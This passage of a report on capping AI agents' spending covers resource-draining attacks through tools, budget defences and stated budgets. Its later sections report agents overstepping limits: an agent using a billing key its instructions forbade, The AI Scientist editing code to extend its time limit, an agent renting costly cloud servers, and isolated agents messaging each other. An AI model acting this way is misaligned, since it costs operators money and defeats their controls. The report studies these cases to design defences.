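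The simulation shows that an agent can follow such a list until something external stops it. It provides less evidence about the defence, because an agent that stops after one lookup uses almost no resources but also does very little research. A useful test would measure how much of the real task the protected agent still completes.

### What attacks through tools have cost in tests

Three studies from 2026 measured how much a malicious tool or add-on can increase an agent's consumption. Their headline figures differ by a factor of several thousand, mainly because they compare different things:

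| Study | Setting | What the ratio compares | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Simulator, six models | Tokens written per query, with and without the attack | 65 to 658 times |
| *Clawdrain* | OpenClaw with real billing, three models | Median tokens read, under attack and in normal use | 2.7 to 16.4 times |
| *Persistent Billable State* | Test sessions on six model families | Tokens read in a whole session and in its first call | Up to 14,293 times |

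*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 658-fold increase in token use, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At the output price of Opus 5.5, which the study didn't test, the cost would rise from a fifth of a cent to $1.15. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller proportional increases in a realistic installation of OpenClaw. A working agent reads its standing instructions and tool descriptions on every call, so its normal consumption is already high and the same amount of waste is a smaller proportional increase.

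The figure of 14,293 compares a session with its own first call, and the sessions opened with requests of only 2 to 10 tokens. Dollar costs are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 and the most expensive normal one 2.5 cents. The average attacked session cost 82 cents, so an attacker who can repeat the attack a thousand times a day could cost the victim $820 a day.

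The victim may not notice anything wrong with the answers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the agent took the resource-intensive route and still completed the task in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Monitors for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs. The attack also slowed other people's normal tasks on the same hardware to about half their usual speed.

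A cap on the total stops such a session only after it has used its whole allowance. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that acts earlier by comparing the size of each prompt with the one before. At its medium setting, it stops a session if the prompt grows in one turn by more than 10,000 tokens, or by both more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the size of the first prompt. In replays of recorded attacks, it stopped most types at the second turn, while the other checks took until turns four to six. It raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 normal cases. However, an agent that opened a 125,000-token research paper would trigger it at once, so an operator whose agents read long documents would need a higher threshold.

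An attacker who knows about the check can make the text grow slowly. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with limits on prompt size, tool calls and total cost. They built seven sessions, most designed to stay below the growth threshold. The combination stopped all seven, after at most 10.5 cents of spending.

### The "Bounded Autonomy" defence

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, designed a defence for companies whose agents do structured work, such as changing flight bookings. Before a task starts, the harness loads a fixed plan of subtasks. The agent decides how to carry out each subtask but can't add new ones, so it can't obtain more budget by inventing work. The design has four main parts:

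1. **One budget per subtask.** The harness estimates what a subtask should need from earlier runs without attacks. It takes this estimate or the largest possible cost of the first call, whichever is higher, and adds 2%. A subtask receives its budget once, and retrying, restarting or renaming it doesn't produce another.
2. **A gateway for every call.** The gateway reserves the largest possible cost of each model call before sending it and settles afterwards. It also checks each result before the agent sees it.
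3. **Completion checked outside the agent.** The harness looks in the company's own records, for instance to see whether a booking has really changed. The next subtask can't start until this check succeeds, whatever the agent or a tool reports.
4. **A small pool for recovery.** The harness sets aside 10% of the task's tokens for subtasks that it has interrupted. It allows three recovery attempts per task and never refills the pool.

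The ledger counts only tokens. At any moment, the total budget *H* is

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃,

where *S* is the number of tokens spent, *P* is the number reserved for calls in flight, and the three *A* terms are unspent tokens held by subtasks, by the common pool and by the recovery pool. With a budget of 500,000, for example, the task might have spent 120,000 tokens and reserved 25,000. Its subtasks might hold another 35,000, which leaves 270,000 in the common pool and 50,000 for recovery. Every transaction moves tokens between these accounts, so total use can't exceed 500,000 as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

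A tool call may use no tokens at all, so an agent could repeat one indefinitely without changing its recorded token use. Chen and colleagues therefore limit calls and time separately. In their tests, they limited each task to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

They tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from a public benchmark. Their only baseline was an agent with the same plan of subtasks but none of the budgets, checks or recovery. These are the results with a Qwen model, at the strongest setting of each attack:

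| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, defended | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% for both |
| Up to four planted messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 43% defended, 57% baseline |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Defended 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 48% defended, 43% baseline |

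The defence cut consumption most, by 77%, against a single huge tool result. A simple limit on the length of tool results might have achieved much of that, but the experiment had no baseline with such a limit or a plain token cap, so it can't separate the effects. The attack stopped after four false errors, so they made little difference to the baseline either. A tool that failed indefinitely would have been a harder test.

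The planted messages were meant to stay in the conversation and cost money repeatedly. Yet up to four of them, at 128 KiB each, raised the baseline's token use less than a single 64 KiB padded result, which raised it to 285,500 tokens. Some of the attacked tasks may have failed early and so used fewer tokens, in which case the figures understate how many tokens the attack can consume.

On normal tasks, the defence had little adverse effect on average. With a DeepSeek model, token use fell by 1.4% and the completion rate rose from 83% to 86%. Results varied by type of task. Telecom tasks used 9% more tokens with Qwen, and completion of retail tasks fell from 69% to 64%, a difference of about two of the 39 tasks.

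Setup takes more work than one would expect from these figures. Chen and colleagues collected normal runs separately for each model and type of task, and each subtask needs a condition that the harness can check. The harness can check a flight change against the booking system, but it has no database that can confirm that an agent has finished improving a codebase.

### When a cap helps the attacker

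A spending cap can make it easier for an attacker to stop an agent. Suppose a company's support agent serves 200 customers a day at 20 cents each, under a shared daily cap of $100. Normal use leaves $60. An attacker whose sessions cost the company $3.40 each, the highest cost Zhang and colleagues measured, can use up that $60 in 18 sessions, and the agent then turns away customers until the next day. Without the cap, those sessions would cost the company about $60 and no customer would lose service.

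The results of *Bounded Autonomy* support this objection. Under the strongest attack with planted messages, the defended agent used fewer tokens than the undefended one but also completed fewer tasks, so an attacker who wanted to stop the work would have had more success against the defended agent.

The usual defense is to divide the budget so that an attack can exhaust only part of it. ReversingLabs quotes security researcher Eilon Cohen, who recommends budgets per user and per session because one exhausted budget can degrade the service for everyone else. If each customer of the support agent can spend at most $1 a day, the attacker needs 60 accounts to use up the spare $60. This limit protects the service only if accounts are hard to create in bulk.

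Per-user budgets don't help when an attacker plants text on a page that the agent reads for everyone. With a limit of 50 cents per customer, 200 genuine customers whose sessions read that page could use up the whole $100, and each of them would be cut off. The operator can also set a budget for each source. Every time the model read the page's text, the harness would count the cost against the page's budget, along with the cost of any further pages it led to. Once the total reached $5 in a day, the harness would remove the page's text from the conversations and stop fetching it, and the agent would carry on without it. An attacker with many websites could spread the cost among them, so unfamiliar sources should also share a limit.

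Giving each subtask its own budget limits how much of a task a malicious input can disrupt. If an agent is reviewing twenty files and one contains text designed to keep it working indefinitely, a $1 limit per file stops that review without affecting the other nineteen. But if later subtasks depend on the interrupted one, the whole task stops unless the harness can recover it.

The recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy* raised the share of tasks that the defended agent completed under attack from 21–31% to 55–64%, depending on the type of attack. Each attempt starts with a new conversation that the harness builds from verified records, without the content it has isolated. An agent that received more tokens but kept the planted text would continue spending tokens to read it.

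The harness can also remove old tool results before any limit takes effect, but it has to keep the facts needed for the task. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested agents with two providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the harness deleted those results, the agents completed two tasks with each provider. When it replaced them with short summaries produced by fixed rules, the agents completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

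A budget can also grow as the harness verifies progress. Zhang and colleagues compared such a budget with a fixed cap of ten cents on 24 long tasks. The agent completed 22 with the growing budget and 13 with the fixed cap. They tested only one model, and a higher fixed cap might have done almost as well, since ten cents is a tight limit for long tasks. But a higher cap also lets an attacker waste more money, whereas the growing budget releases more only after the harness has confirmed a result.

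These smaller budgets still need a cap on their total, and an attacker with enough accounts or websites can reach it. The operator therefore has to decide how much to spend during an attack before stopping the service. For a hobby project, the cap might be $20. A company that loses $5,000 for every hour its support agent is down might set the cap far above normal use and have an alert wake someone well before spending reaches it.

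## How agents respond to a stated budget

An enforced limit can stop an agent at any point, even one call before its final report. If the operator also tells the agent its budget, the agent may plan its work to fit. This requires it to estimate how much the task will need, adjust its effort to the remaining budget, and stop in time to deliver something usable. An agent that does one of these well may still do the others badly.

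### Estimating what a task will need

Lin, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can forecast their own resource use in *BAGEN* (June 2026). They let each agent work without a budget and recorded the run. They replayed the recording up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare that it could no longer finish the task within a set cap.

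An interval earned points only if it contained the true number of tokens remaining, and narrower intervals earned more. An interval that contained the true value scored 1 − *w*/*R*, with a minimum of zero, where *w* was its width in tokens and *R* was the number of tokens remaining. With 10,000 tokens remaining, an estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 0.6. An estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 scores zero because it is too wide, and one of 11,000 to 12,000 scores zero because it excludes the true value.

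The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software bugs from GitHub, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. On successful runs, the share of intervals that contained the true remainder ranged from zero to about half.

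Lin and colleagues conclude that skill at a task and awareness of its budget are only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.35. That figure is uncertain. They attach it to three different pairs of measures, and only 15 combinations can be compared because the warehouse task has no success rate. Across those 15, their published results give a correlation of 0.44 between success and accurate intervals, and 0.45 between success and correct predictions of whether the run would succeed. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. Still, it's clear that the model that does a task best isn't always the best at forecasting. Opus 4.7 fixed the most software faults, but GPT-5.2 Instant gave accurate intervals more often (44% against 30%).

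The models were also late to predict failure. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and changed their forecasts sharply only in the last fifth. Even so, a harness that stopped each run at the first declaration of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. With Opus 4.7, the rule would have stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs.

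Training improved a small Qwen model's ability to recognise failure much more than its ability to estimate amounts. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its intervals still contained the true remaining amount only 47% of the time. Training it to give wider intervals raised this above 90%, but made the estimates too vague to plan with.

A harness can also forecast resource use without asking the model. If a run has used an amount *C* of a resource over *k* turns and will last *T* turns, it will need about (*C*/*k*)*T* − *C* more. In the warehouse task, this formula often predicted spending as well as the models did, though the models usually predicted storage space better. But the formula requires knowing *T*, which is always 12 in the warehouse task and is unknown to an agent fixing a bug.

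None of the recorded runs had a budget, so the experiment measures only forecasting. Other studies examined how agents behave under a budget.

### Adjusting effort to what remains

Early work on stated budgets dealt with single replies. TALE, which gives the model a token budget for its reasoning, cut token use by 68% and accuracy by less than 5%, according to Ye and Tan. Its developers also noticed that models often exceeded tight budgets, which they called token elasticity.

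With agents that use tools, a stated budget can increase spending. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, the paper that introduced a method called BATS, gave web-search agents a limit on the number of times they could use each tool. Some agents also saw a running count of calls used and remaining after each tool result. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard research questions:

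| Calls allowed per tool | Running count shown | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the count, raising the limit from 30 to 100 barely changed how much the agent searched, since it usually stopped after about 14 searches. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the count and a limit of 10 calls matched the agent without the count and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. However, it cost 31% more than the agent without the count at the same limit of 10. This is unsurprising, since the message with the count also included the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources". Across three models and three sets of questions, the count raised accuracy every time, by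 1.0 to 2.6 points. An operator who shows such a count may therefore get better answers but pay more for them.

In October 2026, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues reported in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that small models often ignored the budget they were shown. They told two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents carried out requests in simulated apps by writing Python. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within the budget and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model finished within the limit less than half the time.

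Further training with penalties for overspending improved both results, though no version complied every time. The trained agents also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps available and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32.

The penalty for overspending affected how many tasks agents solved within the budget. Under one rule, an overspent run earned nothing, even if it solved the task. Under another it earned −1, so failing within the budget scored higher than succeeding outside it. Agents under the harsher rule generally kept to the budget best, but they solved fewer tasks within it. On average, they fell 6.0 percentage points short of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points under the milder rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made agents hesitant when little budget remained.

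The models were far smaller than those behind commercial coding agents, and the larger models may follow a stated budget more closely. But the results show that a model can exceed its budget even when it is told exactly how much remains at each point.

### Countdown messages and orders to finish

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave agents a fixed number of model calls. After each tenth of the allowance, the harness added a line with the number of calls used and remaining. At nine tenths, it added a message that began "FINISH NOW" and instructed the agent to submit its best answer on that turn. If an agent reached the limit without submitting an answer, the harness submitted an available one for it.

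Agents shown a countdown didn't always use a large allowance. On a task that involved rebuilding a program from its observed behaviour, an agent using GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, and its score stayed near 64% whether it had 400 calls or 1,200. A second design added separate steps to review progress, propose options and weigh them against the remaining budget. It used nearly its whole allowance, and its score rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200. The added steps also use calls, however, and with Opus 4.8 and 400 calls the second design scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for the simpler one.

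Dahal and colleagues gave every system the countdown, so their results can't show what difference it made.

Model providers now offer similar messages. With Anthropic's task budgets, the company's servers insert a countdown into the conversation that covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. A program can pass on the amount left from an earlier request, but otherwise Anthropic uses the full total. If a harness resumes an agent without passing on this amount, the countdown could therefore restart from the full budget.

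OpenAI added a goal mode to Codex in April 2026. In this mode, Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or exhausts a token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Each message that tells it to continue includes the time elapsed and the tokens used and remaining (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*). When the budget runs out, Codex adds an instruction to wrap up, which Shi's *codex source dive goals* paraphrases as an order to start no new substantive work and to summarise the attempts, evidence, obstacles and best next step. Codex then marks the goal as limited by its budget rather than achieved, so a script that reads the status can distinguish a partial result from a finished one.

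These accounts come from users who examined the software, and OpenAI may have changed the details since. Writing the summary also uses tokens, so if the instruction to write it arrives only after the budget is used up, total usage will exceed the budget.

Later versions may extend the messages to whole run trees. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test version from August in which the main agent and its subagents share one budget, with reminders at thresholds the user can set.

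### What saved the tokens in the code-review experiment

Ye and Tan report a 90% saving from their agent contracts, which combine stated and enforced limits. In their experiment, one agent wrote Python code and another tested it, then either approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted each of 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
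|---|---|---|
| Token cap | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum number of iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Maximum number of model calls | None | 6 |
| Told about the budget | No | Yes |
| Tokens used, on average | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Iterations, on average | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls, on average | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token cap can't explain the saving, because no run reached it. The variance in token use among the runs with contracts was 10.1 million, and a single run at the 50,000-token cap would have raised it to at least 31 million.

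The lower limits on iterations and calls could explain most of the saving. Suppose three in five problems pass at the first iteration, after three model calls, and the rest never pass. Without a contract, the failing runs continue to the sixth iteration and make 18 calls. The averages are then 3.0 iterations and 9.0 calls, as Ye and Tan report. If a contract stops the failing runs after six calls, the average falls to 4.2 calls, close to the reported 4.5. Total token use would fall by 53% if every call used the same number of tokens, and by 85% if each run's token use grew with the square of its number of calls, as it nearly does in a long conversation.

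That leaves a gap between 85% and the reported 90%, or a larger one if use grew more slowly. Telling the agents about their budget may have closed the gap by making their replies shorter. This is a reconstruction from averages, and the actual runs may have differed. To measure the effect of the messages, Ye and Tan would have needed a third group that had the same limits but was not told about them.

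The agents with contracts solved 37 problems and those without solved 42. Ye and Tan call the difference not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). If contracts had no effect on success, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 13% of such experiments. The success rates could still differ, since the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of 2. If contracts reduced success by seven points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about two times in three. Narrowing the uncertainty to three points either way would take around 660 problems.

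The contracts may still be worth using, because agents used about 57,700 tokens per solved problem without them and 6,500 with them. An operator who can leave some problems unsolved would probably use the contracts, but one who needs every problem solved might not.

### When a limit cuts off useful work

Limits can stop an agent that would have succeeded with more time. Lamb and colleagues found that agents which spent more generally solved more tasks, when they also counted successes over budget. Another of Ye and Tan's experiments shows this loss more directly. They gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three combinations of reasoning effort and time limit. If every timed-out puzzle counted as a failure, their percentages correspond to these numbers:

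| Reasoning effort | Time limit | Correct | Timed out | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Low | 60 seconds | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Medium | 90 seconds | 43 | 5 | 2 |

Ye and Tan attribute the rise from 70% to 86% to more reasoning, but a longer time limit might have helped the fastest setting just as much. The settings with no reasoning and with medium reasoning each produced only two wrong answers, and the difference of eight puzzles equals the difference in timeouts. Because effort and time changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

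A limit can also help an agent finish a task. In Ye and Tan's test with 24 crisis-communication tasks, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. With a contract that included an iteration limit and a quality threshold, the agent finished the same task.

### Keeping a reserve for finishing

A single run can also keep a finishing reserve, like the money set aside for a parent's last call. Before each working step, the harness checks that

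remaining budget ≥ largest possible cost of the step + finishing reserve.

If the check fails, the harness sends the agent a message to finish, and from then on allows only actions such as saving files and writing the report. The agent can't use the reserve for another search, even if it ignores the message.

The reserve has to grow with the conversation, because the final call processes the whole conversation again. In the example from the start of the report, the conversation contains 48,000 tokens at step 20. Writing it to the cache on Opus 5.5 costs 24 cents, and a 5,000-token report costs another 10, for a total of 34 cents. At step 100, the total for the same report could be $1.14. Telling an agent to finish at 90% of its budget leaves $5 of a $50 budget, which is more than enough, but only 50 cents of a $5 budget, which may be too little by step 100.

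A reserve helps only if partial work is useful, such as a summary of 15 out of 20 file reviews. An agent's last answer may not be its best. In the study by Dahal and colleagues, agents sometimes produced a correct answer and then submitted a different one. If the harness can check results as they arrive, for example by running tests, it should keep the best one and submit it when the budget runs out.

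### Using stated and enforced limits together

An enforced limit caps what the operator can lose, and a stated budget may help the agent get more done before it reaches that limit. Agents tend to underestimate their needs and notice failure late, so the operator should state a lower budget than the harness enforces. For example, if the enforced limit is $10 and $1.14 of that is reserved for finishing, the operator might tell the agent that it has $8. The agent could then overrun by up to 86 cents without using the reserve.

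The right margin depends on how far the agent usually overruns, which the operator can measure on past tasks. It's also worth running some of those tasks without stating the budget, because seeing the remaining budget can lead an agent to use more of it, as it did for the search agents. If stating the budget increases resource use without improving the results, the operator can leave it out and rely on the enforced limit and the order to finish.

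## Resources that the limits do not count

An enforced limit on an agent's total consumption holds only if all of it passes through a meter that the operator runs and the agent can't change. A cap on metered consumption doesn't limit what the agent uses outside the meter, and the operator pays for that too. For example, a harness may hold an agent and its subtasks to exactly $20 of model calls while they rent $2,000 worth of servers.

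Consumption can escape a limit in four ways:

- Nobody meters the resource, as with these rented servers.
- The agent has a credential, such as an access key, for an account that the limit doesn't cover.
- The agent can edit the limit or the record of what it has used.
- Work goes on outside the recorded run tree, so the ledger charges it to another tree or to none.

### The DN42 bill

In May 2026 an agent set out to index DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. The agent's operator later reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services, and deployed the whole set several times. Community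 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

A cap on model calls would not have limited these charges, because they were for servers and other infrastructure. An AWS budget alert might have come too late. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, notes that AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. If the agent spent at a steady rate over the day or so that it ran, it spent between $2,200 and $3,300 in each interval. It isn't publicly known whether the operator had set up an alert, so the case doesn't show that one failed.

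The story comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a blog post by Lan Tian (2026), a member of the network. The post quotes the agent's first request and the members' chat about it, but the size of the bill comes from an email in which the operator also asked for donations. Kelly could not independently check that email or the original request. One member suspected a scam from the start, and neither InfoQ nor Kelly reports a bankruptcy.

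Other members may also have added to the bill. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's AWS traffic and on trying tarpits, traps that keep automated visitors busy. The operator blamed the repeated deployments. A token count would not include this spending, but the operator is the only source for the amount.

### A key the agent was told not to use

Improvado, which sells marketing data software, has described a similar loss. It was testing agents on a benchmark and meant to stay within a subscription it had already paid for, so that extra runs would cost nothing. A line in the agents' instructions prohibited them from using an access key that was billed per call. Overnight, an agent got stuck, found the key and used it to continue, which cost the company $1,768.

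A cap on the subscription would not have limited this spending, because none of it went through the subscription. The key had no cap, and 161 scripts shared it, which made the charges hard to trace. Improvado later counted $4,167 across five benchmark runs. It puts the average during the spike at about $278 a day, which suggests that the spike lasted about 15 days. Removing the key from the agents' environment brought spending below $2 a day.

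This account is more credible than most because it is a first-hand report of an embarrassing mistake, but Improvado also uses it to promote a product with enforced limits. The company calls the agent obedient, although it broke an explicit instruction. The case shows that a prohibition in a prompt can fail, but not how often, because Improvado doesn't report in how many runs the agent left the key alone.

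### A time limit the agent tried to change

Sakana's AI Scientist, the system that once relaunched its own script, also had a time limit on its experiments, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives as two hours. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the report and links the behavior to minimal sandboxing, meaning that little separated the system's code from the machine it ran on.

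An agent can safely choose its own time limit if it can't change the maximum. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that carry out studies with human participants. The coding agent sets a timeout for its programs, and the surrounding software enforces the maximum.

That system also has a hard limit on storage. Such a limit would have helped with The AI Scientist, which in one run saved a checkpoint at every update and used nearly a terabyte.

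### Work outside the recorded run tree

A run can drop out of its tree when a webhook or file does not pass on the tree ID. Runs in different trees can also work together even though neither started the other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

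Suppose two trees each have a $20 budget. After the first has spent all its money, one of its runs asks a run in the second to finish the job. Both ledgers are correct and neither tree exceeds its cap, but the first task has cost more than $20. If a task could enlist 100 other trees this way, each with a $20 budget, it could use up to $2,000 of their money. A cap on all the trees together would limit the loss, but the operator couldn't tell from the ledgers which task had caused it.

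### Careless use and resource seeking

An agent uses resources carelessly when it consumes more than its task needs and gains nothing from the excess. It seeks resources when it tries to get more money, time or computing capacity because that would help it reach its goal. A careless agent will usually stop when it hits a limit, but one that seeks resources may look for a way around it.

The terabyte of checkpoints resulted from carelessness, as did the duplicate servers in the DN42 case if the operator's explanation is right. The choice of five large servers is harder to classify, because the agent tried to get more capacity but used access that the operator had given it. The forbidden key and the edited time limit come closer to resource seeking, because in both cases the agent ran into a limit and tried to get past it.

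AI safety researchers have long asked whether more capable agents will do this more often. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced systems would try to acquire resources whatever their goals, unless their designers counteracted the tendency. Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, because money and computing capacity are useful for almost any goal.

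The argument depends on four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. More resources would help it reach the goal.
3. The benefit outweighs the cost of getting them, including the risk that someone stops the agent.
4. Nothing in the goal counts against getting them.

If all four hold, acquiring the resources is the agent's best choice, even if the agent isn't hostile and doesn't value money for its own sake.

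### Turner's formal results

Alexander Turner and his co-authors formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), also a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. They say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions.

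Suppose an agent can stop at its budget, which leads to outcome A, or get more money and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. It stays in the outcome it reaches, and only the reward there matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of them A has the highest reward, so the agent should stop. In the other 18 it should get more money. With *k* outcomes available after getting more money, the share of assignments that favour getting it is

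*k*/(*k* + 1),

which approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows.

The theorems cover much more complicated environments, but they also depend on symmetry. In the example, swapping the rewards of A and B turns an assignment of rewards that favours stopping into one that favours getting more money. Every assignment that favours stopping allows three such swaps, because A can trade rewards with B, C or D.

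### Objections to applying the argument to trained models

Eighteen of the 24 reward functions favour seeking money, but that share would equal the probability that a particular agent seeks money only if its developers had picked the rewards at random. Developers who penalise overspending are trying to choose one of the six reward functions that favour stopping, and the theorem cannot be used to predict whether they succeed.

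Trained models may not satisfy the first premise either. A language model isn't an optimal policy, and it may not pursue any single goal consistently. Turner has since argued that the reward used in training shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't necessarily become its goal. The thesis does extend the theory to learned policies, provided that changing their settings could redirect them towards many different outcomes. The extension therefore still relies on counting possible settings, while developers look for particular ones.

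The second premise is often false for small tasks. The twenty file reviews cost $3.79 with caching, and another $1,000 would hardly improve them. But it can become true during a run. At Improvado, the agent had no use for a second key until it got stuck.

In a public debate in 2019 between two AI researchers, Yann LeCun argued that machines would have no drive for power unless people built one in, and that designers could put safeguards into a machine's objective. Stuart Russell replied that the drive can follow from almost any objective, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. They disagree mainly about the fourth premise and about whether designers can foresee everything their safeguards need to cover. Improvado foresaw the problem, but the safeguard it put in a prompt failed.

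The recorded cases support only part of the argument. They show agents trying to get past a limit that blocked a task, but not collecting resources they had no immediate use for. Training could also explain these cases more simply. If developers reward models for completing tasks, the models learn to work around obstacles, and may treat a spending rule as one more obstacle, like a broken test. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by giving agents access to money or time that their current task doesn't need and measuring how often they take it.

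Operators need protection whether an agent has only learned to get past obstacles or has a general tendency to seek resources, because either kind can spend just as much on a key with no spending cap.

### Agents that want only limited means

Some researchers have proposed building agents that don't try to get more resources than they need. One approach uses satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An agent might aim to review twenty files with at least a 95% chance of having found every serious fault. Once a plan meets that standard, the agent has no reason to use more resources.

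An agent that only needs a 95% chance of success may have no reason to spend less. A plan that rents a thousand servers also meets that standard, so the designer has to add a rule that prefers cheaper plans. The 95% standard does give the agent a point at which it can stop checking its work. An agent that tried to make success as certain as possible could keep checking indefinitely. If each check halves the chance of a missed fault, the chance falls from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, but never reaches zero.

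Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, for example, starts from a set of ordinary behaviour, such as what human engineers do, and picks at random from the best fraction *q* of it. If the engineers would take some harmful action with probability *p*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most

*p*/*q*.

Suppose engineers would use a forbidden key in one decision out of 10,000, and the agent chooses from the best tenth of their actions. The agent uses the key in at most one decision out of 1,000, even if the key would always give the best result. Over 50 decisions, however, the upper bound on its chance of using the key at least once rises to 5%. The agent also can't find a good solution that no engineer would have considered.

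An impact penalty lowers an agent's score for changing the world more than its task requires. The agent maximises

task value − *λ* × impact,

where *λ* determines how heavily impact counts. Suppose reviewing the files on the existing server has a value of 10 and no impact, while renting five more servers raises the value to 12 but has an impact of 4. With *λ* = 1, renting scores 8 and the agent stays with one server. With *λ* = 0.25, renting scores 11 and the agent rents them. If *λ* is very high, the agent may not even edit a file. Turner and colleagues developed a version that measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which makes stockpiling resources costly.

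All of these designs have trouble with successors, meaning new agents that an agent creates. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a satisficer could meet its standard by building an agent that maximises the same goal without restraint. An impact penalty that covers only the agent's own abilities may not count what a successor can do. The designer can include the successor's effects in the penalty, but then the agent has to predict them, which is hard if the successor is more capable than the agent.

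The harness can limit the child runs it starts, but not a successor that the agent runs through another provider. The operator therefore needs to control the agent's access to outside accounts, even if the agent is designed to seek few resources.

### Credentials, cloud accounts and bills

The most direct protection is to remove every uncapped credential that an agent could reach. A broker, a separate program that holds the keys, can make approved requests for the agent so that the agent never reads the keys. A broker that approves every request hides the keys but does not limit spending, so it also needs a spending cap. Improvado recommends a separate capped key for each task. Total spending can still reach the sum of those caps, so the account needs its own limit too.

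Keys should also permit only the services that a task needs. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its AWS keys. Its bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. The agency had planned to use an inexpensive model, but the keys gave access to every model. SANS, which trains security specialists, describes the use of honey tokens, which are fake credentials that only raise an alarm. They can reveal that someone or something is trying keys it shouldn't use.

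Limits on the cloud account can block resources that the harness doesn't count. AWS customers can prevent an account from starting large servers and can set quotas on its resources. Kelly points out that AWS applies both rules when it receives a request, so they don't depend on delayed billing data. A quota of eight virtual processors would have blocked even the first of the DN42 agent's servers. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent workload, so that strict rules don't affect other programs. It also recommends alerts for when an agent starts a server. These alerts can arrive within minutes.

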